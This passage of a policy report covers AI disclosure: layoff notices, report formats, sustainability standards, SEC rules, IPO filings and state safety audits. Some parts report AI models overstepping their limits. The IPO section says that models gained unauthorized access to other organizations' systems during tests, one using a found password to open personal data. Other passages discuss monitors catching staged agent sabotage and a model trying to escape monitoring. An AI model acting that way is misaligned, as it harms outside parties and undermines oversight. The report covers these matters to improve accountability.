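AI also affects places that have no data center. If an insurer replaces claims staff with software, the town where they worked loses those jobs, though the software may run far away. Layoff notices are a good place to report this because they already identify the workplace and the number of workers.

New York employers with at least 50 full-time workers must generally give the state 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. In March 2025, the state's labor department added a question to the notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason for the layoff. Employers that answer yes then name the technology, such as AI or robots. According to press reports in early 2026, none of the about 160 companies that had filed notices since the change, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had answered yes.

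That result does not show that nobody in New York lost a job to AI. A company may avoid naming AI because doing so invites bad publicity, or because its managers honestly see the cuts as a reorganization. Other companies credit AI for cuts they made because sales were weak, since investors may like to hear that a company is becoming more efficient. The form also misses small layoffs and jobs a company leaves empty when people quit.

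The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a Senate bill from Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter. They would report layoffs substantially due to AI, positions left unfilled because of it, people hired because of it, and workers they retrained. The department would publish the results. Counting unfilled positions and new hires would give a fuller picture than New York's question, but companies would still have to decide which of these changes AI caused. The senators introduced the bill in November 2025, so it has the same January deadline as S. 4213.

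Even an honest company may have no single correct figure for how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose a support center has 200 workers. It loses a client that provided 25% of its work, and an AI system takes over 40% of the work on every account. The center now needs 90 workers, so it lays off 110. The arithmetic is correct whether the manager counts the lost client first, which attributes 50 layoffs to the client and 60 to AI, or counts AI first, which attributes 80 to AI and only 30 to the client.

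| Order of counting | Layoffs due to the lost client | Layoffs due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Client first | 50 | 60 |
| AI first | 30 | 80 |

Real cases are harder because managers have to guess how much work the AI system has replaced. A company may also stop hiring because it expects next year's model to do the work, or lay people off to pay for AI computing power without automating any of their tasks.

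A law could rely less on employers' judgment by asking for facts about layoffs instead of their cause. An employer could report which tasks the laid-off workers did, whether an AI system now does any of those tasks, and how many people the company employs in the same occupation elsewhere. Researchers could then compare similar workplaces that did and did not adopt AI, which would give better evidence of the cause than a manager's opinion.

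The duty to report job losses has to fall mainly on employers. An AI developer knows how many customers pay for its model but usually doesn't know whether those customers have dismissed anyone, so it can report reliably only on its own workforce.

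## What format could the reports take?

A company could publish information about safety and local effects in a yearly company report, a report on each model, a report on each site, a notice after an event, or entries in a public database. The format affects how soon readers get the information and what they can compare it with.

| Format | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly company report | Long-term safety strategy, resources, who makes decisions | Readers may wait more than a year for a fact, and totals hide individual sites |
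| Report on each model | Test results and safeguards | Leaves out plans for later models |
| Report on each site | Power, water, noise, jobs, tax breaks | Leaves out decisions at headquarters |
| Notice after an event | Incidents, pauses, weakened promises, layoffs | Gives no picture of normal operation |
| Public database | Comparing companies, sites and years | Entries are too short to hold an argument |

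A safety strategy fits best in a yearly company report because it changes slowly and applies to every model. Test results need a separate report for each model, since a company may release several in a year. The transparency reports required by state law already work this way. A company should also publish a notice within days when it pauses training or weakens a promise. If OpenAI had reported only once a year, the public might not have learned of its pauses in August and September 2026 until 2027.

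Local effects belong in a report on each site, with the main figures copied into a database so residents can compare their data center with others. Notices suit unusual local events, such as when a data center runs its diesel generators for a week.

Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database, set up by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track near misses. They proposed that developers record who was involved in each incident, what caused it and how the company responded. Other developers could see these records only if they contributed their own. This would give developers a reason to take part, but the public would learn little unless someone also published the number and type of near misses.

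### Why company averages are of little use to a town

A company might have ten data centers, nine in cool places that each use 20 million litres of water a year and one in a dry county that uses 900 million. The average would be 108 million litres per site, less than an eighth of what the dry county supplies.

The next year, the company cuts water use at each of the nine cool sites to 5 million litres, while use at the tenth site rises to 1,000 million. The company's total falls by 3%, but the dry county has to supply 11% more. Residents who read only the company report would think the demand on their water was falling.

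A company-wide total works well for carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate wherever a company emits it. Water use, noise and generator exhaust mostly affect the area where they occur.

### What 50 large companies reported about AI

*Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a 2025 review by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for Partnership on AI, examined what 50 companies had disclosed about AI. Half were technology companies, including AI developers, chip makers and entertainment groups. The other half were in retail, healthcare, financial services and car making. The reviewers chose mostly very large companies and aimed for a mix of types. Because the sample was not random, the results do not describe companies in general.

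The review covered the latest financial reports, sustainability reports, and AI reports or policies available on July 31, 2025. These came to more than 200 documents and probably over 10,000 pages. It excluded websites and publicity material. A company counted as covering a topic if its documents contained any relevant language. Borderline cases also counted.

| Topic | All 50 | Technology | Other |
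|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of breaking laws on technology | 84% | 88% | 80% |
| Gains in efficiency from AI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Effects on the workforce | 32% | 44% | 20% |
| Environmental harm from AI | 30% | 48% | 12% |
| Concerns that outsiders had raised | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Effects on national or global security | 6% | 12% | 0% |

Companies were much more likely to cover risks to themselves than effects on workers or the environment. About 28% described how they consulted people outside the company, but only 10% described the concerns those people raised.

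Two gaps in the companies' reports matter most for a disclosure duty. Almost everything they published about AI's effects on people and society was narrative, such as principles and policies, with hardly any numbers. They also left out the risks of specific models. Some companies mentioned their model cards, but none of the formal reports included the cards' findings. A shareholder who read only the annual report would not learn that a model had come close to a danger threshold.

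The review has some weaknesses. Allison-Hope and colleagues did not name the companies, so readers cannot check the scores, and they say they may have missed some disclosures. They also conclude that companies need better guidance, which Partnership on AI was already planning to write. But the low figures are more convincing because the scoring was generous. A single relevant sentence about jobs would have counted.

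### Partnership on AI's draft recommendations

That guidance appeared as a draft in July 2026. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is voluntary and meant for companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. It has ten recommendations in four parts:

- Governance covers the roles of the board and managers. A company might disclose which directors are responsible for AI and whether executives face penalties when the company breaks its commitments.
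- Strategy covers how AI affects the company's business, how the company's use of AI affects people and the environment, and what outsiders think about it. One suggested figure is the percentage of revenue from high-risk uses, such as law enforcement.
- Risk management, which also covers impacts and opportunities, is about how the company finds, ranks and handles them. A company might explain what would make it alert the board or the public, and how many people and how much money it assigns to the work.
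- Metrics and targets cover how the company measures its progress. Suggested subjects include safety incidents, audit results, job numbers and effects on communities.

The draft would cover some of what a checkable safety plan needs, especially the resources for safety work and who has final authority. It does not specifically call for the plan's assumptions or the conditions under which a company would stop development.

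It is weaker still on local effects. Community impact appears only as an example of something to measure, with no unit and no breakdown by site, so a company could follow all ten recommendations without publishing any figures that a town could use. Partnership on AI argues that AI metrics are at an early stage and that many of AI's effects are not suited to quantitative measurement. That is true of an effect such as lost privacy, but water meters already record how much a data center uses.

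The draft also matches eight types of report with six groups of readers. It lists model cards as mainly for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, and European sustainability statements as mainly for investors, regulators, and groups such as charities and unions. Residents are not a separate group, and none of the eight types is specifically for reporting on a site. BSR's *Aligning Transparency and Disclosure Practices with Human Rights Responsibilities* (2025), a guide from a sustainability consultancy, similarly distinguishes company reports from documents about models and systems. It says AI developers write most of their model documents for technical readers and rarely disclose effects on people.

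### Fitting AI into existing sustainability standards

Partnership on AI borrowed its four parts from standards that many companies already use. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) writes standards for what companies report to investors. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) set out what companies must publish under EU law. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) writes standards for reporting on companies' effects on the economy, the environment and people. Companies that use GRI's standards make up 62% of the world's stock market value, according to Eco News' *GRI is top choice for sustainability reporting worldwide* (2026).

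| Partnership on AI | ISSB | ESRS | GRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Governance | Governance | Governance |
| Strategy | Strategy | Strategy | Strategy, policies and practices |
| Risk management | Risk management | Management of impacts, risks and opportunities | Policies and actions on each material topic |
| Metrics and targets | Metrics and targets | Metrics and targets | Targets and indicators for each material topic |
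| *Materiality test* | Financial | Double | Impact |
| *Where AI goes now* | A risk or opportunity, or part of another topic | A company-specific topic, or part of another topic | A material topic with measures the company defines |

None of the three has an AI topic, and neither do the ISSB's 77 industry standards, known as the SASB Standards, which date from 2018. A company therefore has to decide whether AI is material and then choose its own measures. Two AI developers could both comply fully and still publish figures that aren't comparable.

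This is unlikely to change soon. GRI's *Draft GSSB Work Program 2026-2028* (2026) identifies AI as a gap and proposes a new standard on the effects of digital technology, including AI and data privacy. It also proposes revising GRI's standards on local communities and water, which date from 2016 and 2018. Work on the new standard cannot start until it is fully funded, and the revisions have to wait for other projects to finish. The ISSB's active projects are on nature, human capital and helping companies apply its existing standards, according to the G&A Institute, a sustainability consultancy.

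#### The revised European standards

The ESRS matter most for a disclosure duty because they are law. *ESRS 1* (2026), drafted by EFRAG for the European Commission, requires a company to add "entity-specific" disclosures if the standards do not cover a material topic in enough detail. An AI developer covered by the rules therefore cannot leave out a material safety risk just because no AI standard exists.

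The Commission adopted a shorter version of the standards on July 3, 2026. This version has over 60% fewer mandatory data points and over 70% fewer data points in total, according to *The European Commission has adopted revised sustainability reporting standards*, a notice from Poland's audit regulator, PANA. It came into force on November 10 and applies to financial years starting in 2027, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*. Companies that already have to report may use it a year early, but most of the first reports under it will appear in 2028.

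The CSRD now applies to far fewer companies, covering only those with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026). These thresholds could exclude a small AI developer with a powerful model because they do not take into account what a company's technology can do.

Most leading AI developers are American, so the separate version for groups with parent companies outside the EU is more relevant to them. That version, EFRAG's *ESRS-40a Exposure Draft* (2026), came out in July and also provides for entity-specific disclosures. EFRAG planned to send its final advice to the Commission in early 2027.

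The revised standards also prohibit companies from including entity-specific information that is not material, according to IBR-IRE, the Belgian institute of auditors. This should keep reports short, but it makes the European statement a poor place for a complete list of data centers. A company might have to leave out a site it considers unimportant, even if the neighbors disagree. A separate site report avoids this problem.

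### Making reports comparable

A standard entry needs the same fields every year: what the company measured, the result, the period, which sites or models the figure covers, the evidence behind it, what has changed, and who is responsible. Even an accurate number can mislead without the period and coverage. For example, "We used 300 million litres" could refer to one building in winter or a whole campus for a year.

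Reports are much easier to use when their data is machine-readable. XBRL, a common format for financial reports, attaches a label to each figure so that software can find it. A researcher could then collect the peak power demand of 500 data centers in minutes instead of copying it from 500 PDFs. GRI released a set of digital labels for its standards in 2025. EFRAG consulted on labels for the revised ESRS until November 11, 2026, and planned to finish them by the end of the year. The labels also need shared definitions, because if each AI company invents its own safety measures, software can collect the results but cannot compare them.

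Common terms can have several meanings. Partnership on AI, for example, uses "transparency report" for a report on how a company handles user data and enforces its content rules, which is not what the state safety laws mean by it. "Safety staff" could mean 40 researchers who study loss of control, or 2,000 people, including content moderators. A law should define such terms and keep the definitions fixed for several years. If a definition has to change, companies should publish one year's figure under both the old and new definitions, so readers can tell a real change from a change in counting.

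The list of changes that Zhu proposes for safety frameworks would also work for yearly and site reports, and it should include any targets the company has dropped. If a company stops reporting its highest daily water use, it should have to say so, so that residents don't have to notice the missing row themselves.

### The danger of boilerplate

Companies can also easily fill standard fields with meaningless text. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that many companies listed a risk such as bias or privacy without explaining how severe or likely it was. Some reports also appeared to use boilerplate, though they did not count how many.

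A simple way to test whether a disclosure is specific is to put another company's name in it. "AI may expose us to legal, ethical and reputational risks" fails because it would still be true of almost any large company. A more specific report would include results such as "Our monitors missed 48 of 400 staged attacks."

Partnership on AI and the revised ESRS both tell companies to leave out whatever is not material, to prevent padding. IBR-IRE expects this to support shorter reports that are less like checklists. But a company could also leave out an embarrassing figure by deciding that it is not material.

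The reports would be better if they combined a short list of compulsory figures with more freedom elsewhere. Every company would fill in the compulsory fields, even when the answer is zero, but would have to add an explanation only if it missed a target or a figure changed by more than, say, 10%. Companies would then write less, and mostly about things readers might want explained.

### Two sample entries

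Larkmoor AI is an invented company that develops frontier models and runs its own data centers. Its entries for 2027 might look like this:

| Field | Safety milestone | Site entry |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Catching sabotage by AI agents | Drinking water at the Cedar Flats data center |
| Measure | Share of staged sabotage attempts that monitors catch within 10 minutes | Water bought from the town: yearly total and highest day |
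| Result | 352 of 400 (88%), which misses the target of 95% | 412 million litres; 2.9 million on July 19 |
| Period | Test from November 1 to 12, 2027 | January 1 to December 31, 2027 |
| Boundary | All models that staff use to write code, but not models still in training | Buildings 1 to 3, but not the construction of building 4 or the water that power plants use |
| Source of evidence | Test logs; an outside laboratory designed the attempts | The town utility's meter and monthly bills |
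| Change since last year | Down from 92%, but on a harder test; up to 96% on the 2026 test | Up 107 million litres (35%): 98 million from building 3, which opened in March, and 9 million from buildings 1 and 2 |
| Responsible officer | Head of safety research | Director of site operations |

The row on changes keeps readers from misreading the safety entry. The headline result fell by four percentage points, but Larkmoor's monitors did better on the old test than they had before. Larkmoor ran both tests in 2027. If it had run only the new one, readers could not have told whether the monitors had become worse or the test had become harder.

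The same row in the site entry shows that most of the extra water went to a new building. An engineer might conclude that the older buildings are performing about as well as before. The town still has to supply all 412 million litres, and on the peak day it supplied more than two and a half times the daily average.

The two entries have the same fields, but the water figure is much stronger evidence. The utility has its own meter and no obvious reason to favor Larkmoor. The safety figure's reliability depends on whether the staged attempts resemble what a real model would do, which is hard to know even with the full logs.

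The boundary of the safety entry also excludes models still in training, so the entry would not cover an incident at Larkmoor like OpenAI's in September 2026, which involved an agent in training. Larkmoor would need a second entry for these models, with its own test and target.

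## What can investors learn from the reports, and how can they check them?

Investors already have a legal right to some information about AI safety and data centers. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires publicly traded companies to disclose financially material information, and shareholders can sue over false statements. These rights are stronger than any that residents have, but they mostly cover facts that could affect a company's share price.

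### What securities law already requires

A listed company files an annual report on Form 10-K, which describes its business, its material risks and any known trends likely to affect its results. Between regular reports, it must announce certain events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require a notice, while others, such as cyberattacks, require one only if the company judges them material. A company selling shares to the public for the first time files a Form S-1, which contains its prospectus.

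These general duties cover AI even where a form does not mention it. If a developer knows that a safety problem will probably delay a model expected to earn a third of next year's revenue, it must disclose the likely delay in its next annual report.

For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. A 2% chance of losing $10 billion could matter to investors about as much as a near-certain loss of $200 million. The company's size matters too. A $200 million loss would probably be material for a company that earns $500 million a year, but perhaps not for one that earns $100 billion.

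One rule instead sets a dollar threshold for government proceedings over pollution. A company must disclose a proceeding if it expects a penalty of $300,000 or more, although it may choose a higher threshold of up to $1 million. Even a trillion-dollar company would therefore have to report a case over unpermitted gas turbines if the expected fine reached its threshold. The rule covers discharges into the environment, so it probably leaves out noise and water use.

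Companies face the strictest liability for a prospectus, because buyers who sue over a material falsehood need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. The 1995 law that protects honest forecasts also excludes initial public offerings (IPOs).

A company can also mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for saying its risks had not materially changed when it had already found a flaw that exposed users' data.

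### Cases over exaggerated claims about AI

"AI washing" means overstating how much a company uses AI or how well its AI works. In March 2024, the SEC settled its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers. Delphia had falsely claimed that it used clients' data in AI that helped choose investments. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Together they paid $400,000.

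Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, settled with the SEC in January 2025 without a fine. The SEC found that Presto's AI system for drive-through orders had at first belonged to another company, and that Presto's own version needed human help with most orders. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors were completing them by hand. The rules against fraud applied even though Nate was a private company.

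Investors are bringing their own cases over companies' claims about AI. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) cite 7 such securities class actions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025. They call this a near-exponential rise. The number did double from 2023 to 2024, but three figures are too few to establish an exponential trend.

All four SEC cases concerned specific claims that investors could compare with the facts. Investors could check a specific claim about safety in the same way. If a company told them that outside experts test every model before release, one untested model would prove the claim false. Courts often treat vague optimism as something no reasonable investor would rely on, so a company that promises to "balance" progress and safety runs little legal risk. Securities law therefore gives companies another reason to keep their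 safety promises vague.

### The proposal for AI incident notices

Strauss and O'Reilly's team at the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, want the SEC to treat AI much as it treats cybersecurity. The agency issued guidance on cyber risks in 2011 and binding rules in 2023. Companies now describe how they manage those risks every year, and report a material attack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The proposal for AI has five parts:

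1. The SEC would publish guidance, with examples, on which AI events and risks are material.
2. Form 8-K would have a new item for material AI incidents.
3. The annual report would have a standing section on a company's AI strategy, oversight, risks and dependence on suppliers, with machine-readable labels.
4. The SEC would keep prosecuting AI washing and fraud.
5. Congress and the SEC would make it harder for very large companies to avoid public reporting by staying private.

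A company would file an incident notice based on how the incident affects its business. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, or the sudden loss of another company's model that a product needs. Companies would also watch for internal warning signs, such as a jump in successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The first version of the proposal, the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), suggested that companies could easily use such figures to trigger a filing. In the later version, the figures only prompt a company's lawyers to consider filing.

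To show that investors lack this information, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned business deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety. Of the filings with enough text to classify, an AI model rated 4,952 as positive in tone, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Annual reports covered risks more often. In their 2024 reports, 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk, though often in boilerplate.

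The largest technology companies filed few of the notices. Amazon filed 14 and Microsoft 10 in almost three years. Strauss and colleagues conclude that these companies need a mandatory annual section. But Amazon may have filed so few because few AI events are big enough to be material for it. In that case, an annual section limited to material facts would leave out the same events.

Because the proposal focuses on business effects, it would also be poor at warning of extreme risks. If a model tried to escape monitoring during a test and failed, the company would probably not have to file a report, because no customer would have lost service. Strauss and colleagues accept that no disclosure system will fix every AI risk, but they prefer this approach because legislators, courts and investors already understand it.

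### The SEC's position

According to Strauss and colleagues, SEC chair Paul Atkins argues that companies should base their disclosures on financial materiality and "stick to business". In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report its material effects. Atkins responded that existing rules require companies to report material effects, and warned against writing detailed requirements for each new technology.

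The SEC has been more willing to act against false claims. In February 2025, it set up a unit whose priorities include fraud involving AI. It has withdrawn a proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when financial firms use AI to guide investors. Under Atkins, the agency's approach has therefore been to punish lies about AI without specifying what companies must disclose about it.

### From private companies to public filings

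Most private companies do not have to file any of the regular reports. Before 2012, a large company generally had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record. The JOBS Act raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income, and excluded employees paid in shares from the count. Hundreds of people can also invest through one special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold their shares, and count as a single shareholder.

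Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people who invest through these vehicles. They would also require a company to report once it has raised, for example, $1 billion privately or has 250 shareholders. When they wrote this in October 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private. Two of the three have since become subject to public reporting without any such change in the law, because they needed more money than private investors would easily provide or saw other advantages in a listing.

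xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in May and raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its shares began trading on November 19. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June, but had not decided when to go public, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. A company can keep such a draft private until shortly before it starts marketing its shares.

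#### Anthropic's warnings

Risks take up nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models could already meaningfully help people develop biological and other weapons. It also admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had bypassed them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

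A long list of risks does not show that a company is being candid. Wang (2026) explains in a Reuters report on SpaceX that companies are legally required to disclose risk factors, and that doing so also shields them from later liability. Anthropic therefore had a reason to list every danger it could think of. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down existential risk by mentioning it briefly and impersonally. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The warnings that journalists quoted from the prospectus attribute the concern to people inside and outside the company, and give no probability.

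The most useful passages describe what has already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills, one used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight. The state safety laws might not have required Anthropic to report this, since they mostly cover incidents in which someone is killed or injured or a model deceives its developer.

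Investors also learned about a conflict between safety and revenue. Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, so a long pause in development would be expensive. Investors could use these commitments to estimate the cost of a pause and help judge whether Anthropic could afford to keep a promise to stop.

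#### SpaceX's figures on AI and power

SpaceX's amended filing, *S-1/A* (2026), discloses more about data centers. It reports $12.7 billion of capital spending on AI in 2025, or 61% of the company's total. The rated power draw of its AI computers reached about 1 gigawatt by the end of March 2026, up from 0.3 gigawatts a year earlier. The company also agreed in early 2026 to buy another $925 million of gas turbines, according to Gizmodo.

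These figures help investors judge how fast the business is growing and how much it depends on gas. They are company-wide totals, so residents near one site can't use them to find out what its turbines emit. On safety, SpaceX warned that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of xAI's chatbot, Grok, increase the risk of exploitative images and of action by regulators.

Being part of a larger company can reduce what xAI has to disclose. A safety failure that would have been material for xAI alone may be too small to be material for a group that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

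### How investors can check what they read

An investor can start by comparing a company's documents with each other. A developer has reasons to sound safe in its marketing and safety reports, but to list every weakness in its prospectus. If it tells customers that its monitoring is reliable but tells investors that its models are getting better at evading monitors, the investor can ask which tests support each statement.

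Investors can compare a company's reports over time to see what it has changed or dropped. Anthropic's first annual report should arrive in early 2027, and readers could check whether the company still describes its safeguards as incomplete. Comparing different companies is harder without common measures. One developer may report more incidents than another because it looks for them more carefully, so investors would also need to know how many tests each company ran.

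Local records offer a better check on data centers. In an interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes distinguishes computing capacity a company has contracted from capacity that has power, permits and a working connection. Investors can use air permits and utility filings to judge how much of the promised capacity is likely to open on time. For example, xAI received permission in March 2026 to build a 41-turbine power plant in Southaven, Mississippi.

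Large investors can also question directors. Good questions have answers that someone can later check:

- Who can delay a model release, and when did someone last do so?
- How much revenue would the company lose if it paused its largest training run for six months?
- Which data centers still need permits, and what will the company pay if they open late?
- How much insurance does the company have against harm that its models cause to others?

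SEC rules generally bar a company from giving material information only to selected investors in such meetings, so an answer that would move the share price has to be public.

#### Shareholder resolutions

Shareholders can ask for a report by putting a resolution to a vote at the annual meeting. In 2024, resolutions for more disclosure about the use of AI won about 38% of votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix. In May 2025, Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to explain how it would meet its climate commitments as its data centers use more energy. Most resolutions are advisory, so even a majority would not force the company to act, but a large minority can persuade managers to publish something.

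From November 2025 until October 2026, SEC staff stopped reviewing most company requests to leave resolutions off the ballot. This gave companies more freedom to exclude a resolution, because they could do so after declaring that they had a reasonable basis. If few resolutions came to a vote in 2026, that would therefore be weak evidence that investors had lost interest.

Newly listed companies are even harder to influence. Under SEC rules, a shareholder must have held $25,000 of shares for a year, or smaller amounts for longer, before proposing a resolution. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading therefore cannot propose one before November 2027. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, a special class of shares will also let the founders largely control the company as long as enough of them stay.

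#### Surveys of companies

Investors who own shares in thousands of companies cannot question every board, so some use surveys. The AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO, asks companies in many industries about their AI policies and oversight. It is based on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. A common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, and investors may learn something from a refusal to answer. But participation is voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide are probably the least likely to take part. A survey can also show that a company has a policy without showing whether its staff follow it.

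### Harm that costs shareholders nothing

The financial test can miss harm that a company never pays for, such as noise that keeps a data center's neighbors awake but breaks no law.

Defenders of the test reply that serious harm usually ends up costing the company money. Local opposition is the clearest example, because residents can delay a permit. Rolfes argues that delays to data centers would hurt both Anthropic's growth and its profit margins. If a site would earn $800 million a year, a six-month delay would cost the company $400 million, which could easily exceed the cost of quieter cooling fans. But residents have the most bargaining power before a site opens, and once it has its permits, noise from the fans may cost the company very little.

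Lawsuits can have a similar effect if people can prove who harmed them. In May 2025, a court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of a teenager, which a chatbot had allegedly encouraged. It is much harder to win a case over a small increase in lung disease across a county, or over jobs that disappeared for several reasons.

Shareholders' losses from an extreme accident are capped because shares cannot fall below zero. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an accident that does $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $1 billion. Everyone else bears at least $19 billion. A pension fund that owns shares in the whole economy would care about some of that damage, but the legal test is based on the value of the one company.

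Insurance could bring more of the cost of accidents into a company's accounts, since an insurer that had to pay for them would charge a risky developer more. Investors could then compare companies' premiums, as they do interest rates on corporate debt. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Without full coverage, premiums would reflect only the smaller accidents that insurers expect to pay for.

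## What can an outside auditor establish about a safety report?

An auditor can check a company's documents against its records, its models and what its staff say, whereas investors mostly have to compare one company document with another. The auditor could use these checks to answer three questions, some with more confidence than others.

| Question | Example of a company's claim | How an auditor could check it | How firm the answer can be |
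|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance: did the company do what it said? | "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release" | Compare dated test logs with release dates | Firm, if the promise is specific and the logs are complete |
| Measurement: are its results sound? | "The model completed only 3 of 100 dangerous tasks" | Repeat the test and try harder to make the model succeed | Moderate, because a better method might give a different result |
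| Safety: is the system safe enough? | "The remaining risk is acceptable" | Weigh all the evidence against a standard for acceptable risk | Weak, because nobody has agreed on a standard and tests cover few real situations |

An auditor can most easily establish whether a company followed its safety plan, because tests and release decisions leave dated records. It is harder to establish whether the company measured its model's abilities accurately. If outside specialists get the model to complete 30 of 100 test tasks and the company reported fewer, they have shown that the company's figure was too low, but a more skilled team might reach 50. Whether the model is safe also depends on how much risk the public should have to accept, and an auditor has no special authority to decide that.

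A clean audit can therefore mislead anyone who assumes it covers all three questions. A company whose danger threshold is far too lenient could still pass a compliance audit.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

The Illinois law requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit it, starting January 1, 2028. A company that first qualifies around or after that date has 90 days from qualifying to hire an auditor. The audit rules set no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

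The Illinois General Assembly's text of the state's AI safety law limits the audit to one section, which contains the duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so an auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident. Two law firms' summaries, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and one by Cooley, describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole law.

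The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the law. But it can impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking. These rules are reasonable for a file on biological weapons, but an auditor who cannot take notes or keep copies will find it hard to defend a critical finding later.

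The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied". The report must describe and explain any material deviations, and may recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. It must list the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

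The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company keeps the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The audit rules entitle state officials only to the redacted version. But the law also exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" state officials from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to have one sometimes.

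#### What the law leaves open

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the audit rules do not define these standards and practices or name a body to write them. In the United States, the phrase usually refers to accountants' rules for auditing financial statements, and those rules do not cover how to test an AI model.

"Substantially complied" has no definition. Suppose a company promised to test six models before release, but tested five on time and the sixth two days late. One auditor might report substantial compliance with one deviation, while another might decide that a late test defeats the purpose of the promise.

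The law also leaves unclear how far an auditor can go beyond documents. It mentions access to "materials" but not interviews with staff or experiments on the models. An auditor could probably complete the required report without testing a model. However, the ban on misleading statements gives a determined auditor a reason to examine the measurements too, because a company that published a result it knew to be worthless might have violated the ban.

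Federal law might eventually settle who sets the standards. The draft Great American AI Act would have a federal center license the organizations that audit large developers, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). Illinois would let companies follow designated federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules required audits at least as strict.

### Why California and New York dropped their audits

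Illinois succeeded in requiring audits after two larger states had given up on them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists annual independent audits among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a narrower audit to SB 53, which would have checked whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The committee delayed the start until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September, legislators had removed the audit "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's later analysis. The bill's opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, while Anthropic supported it. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that removing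 the audits weakened OpenAI's complaint that such regulation would stifle innovation.

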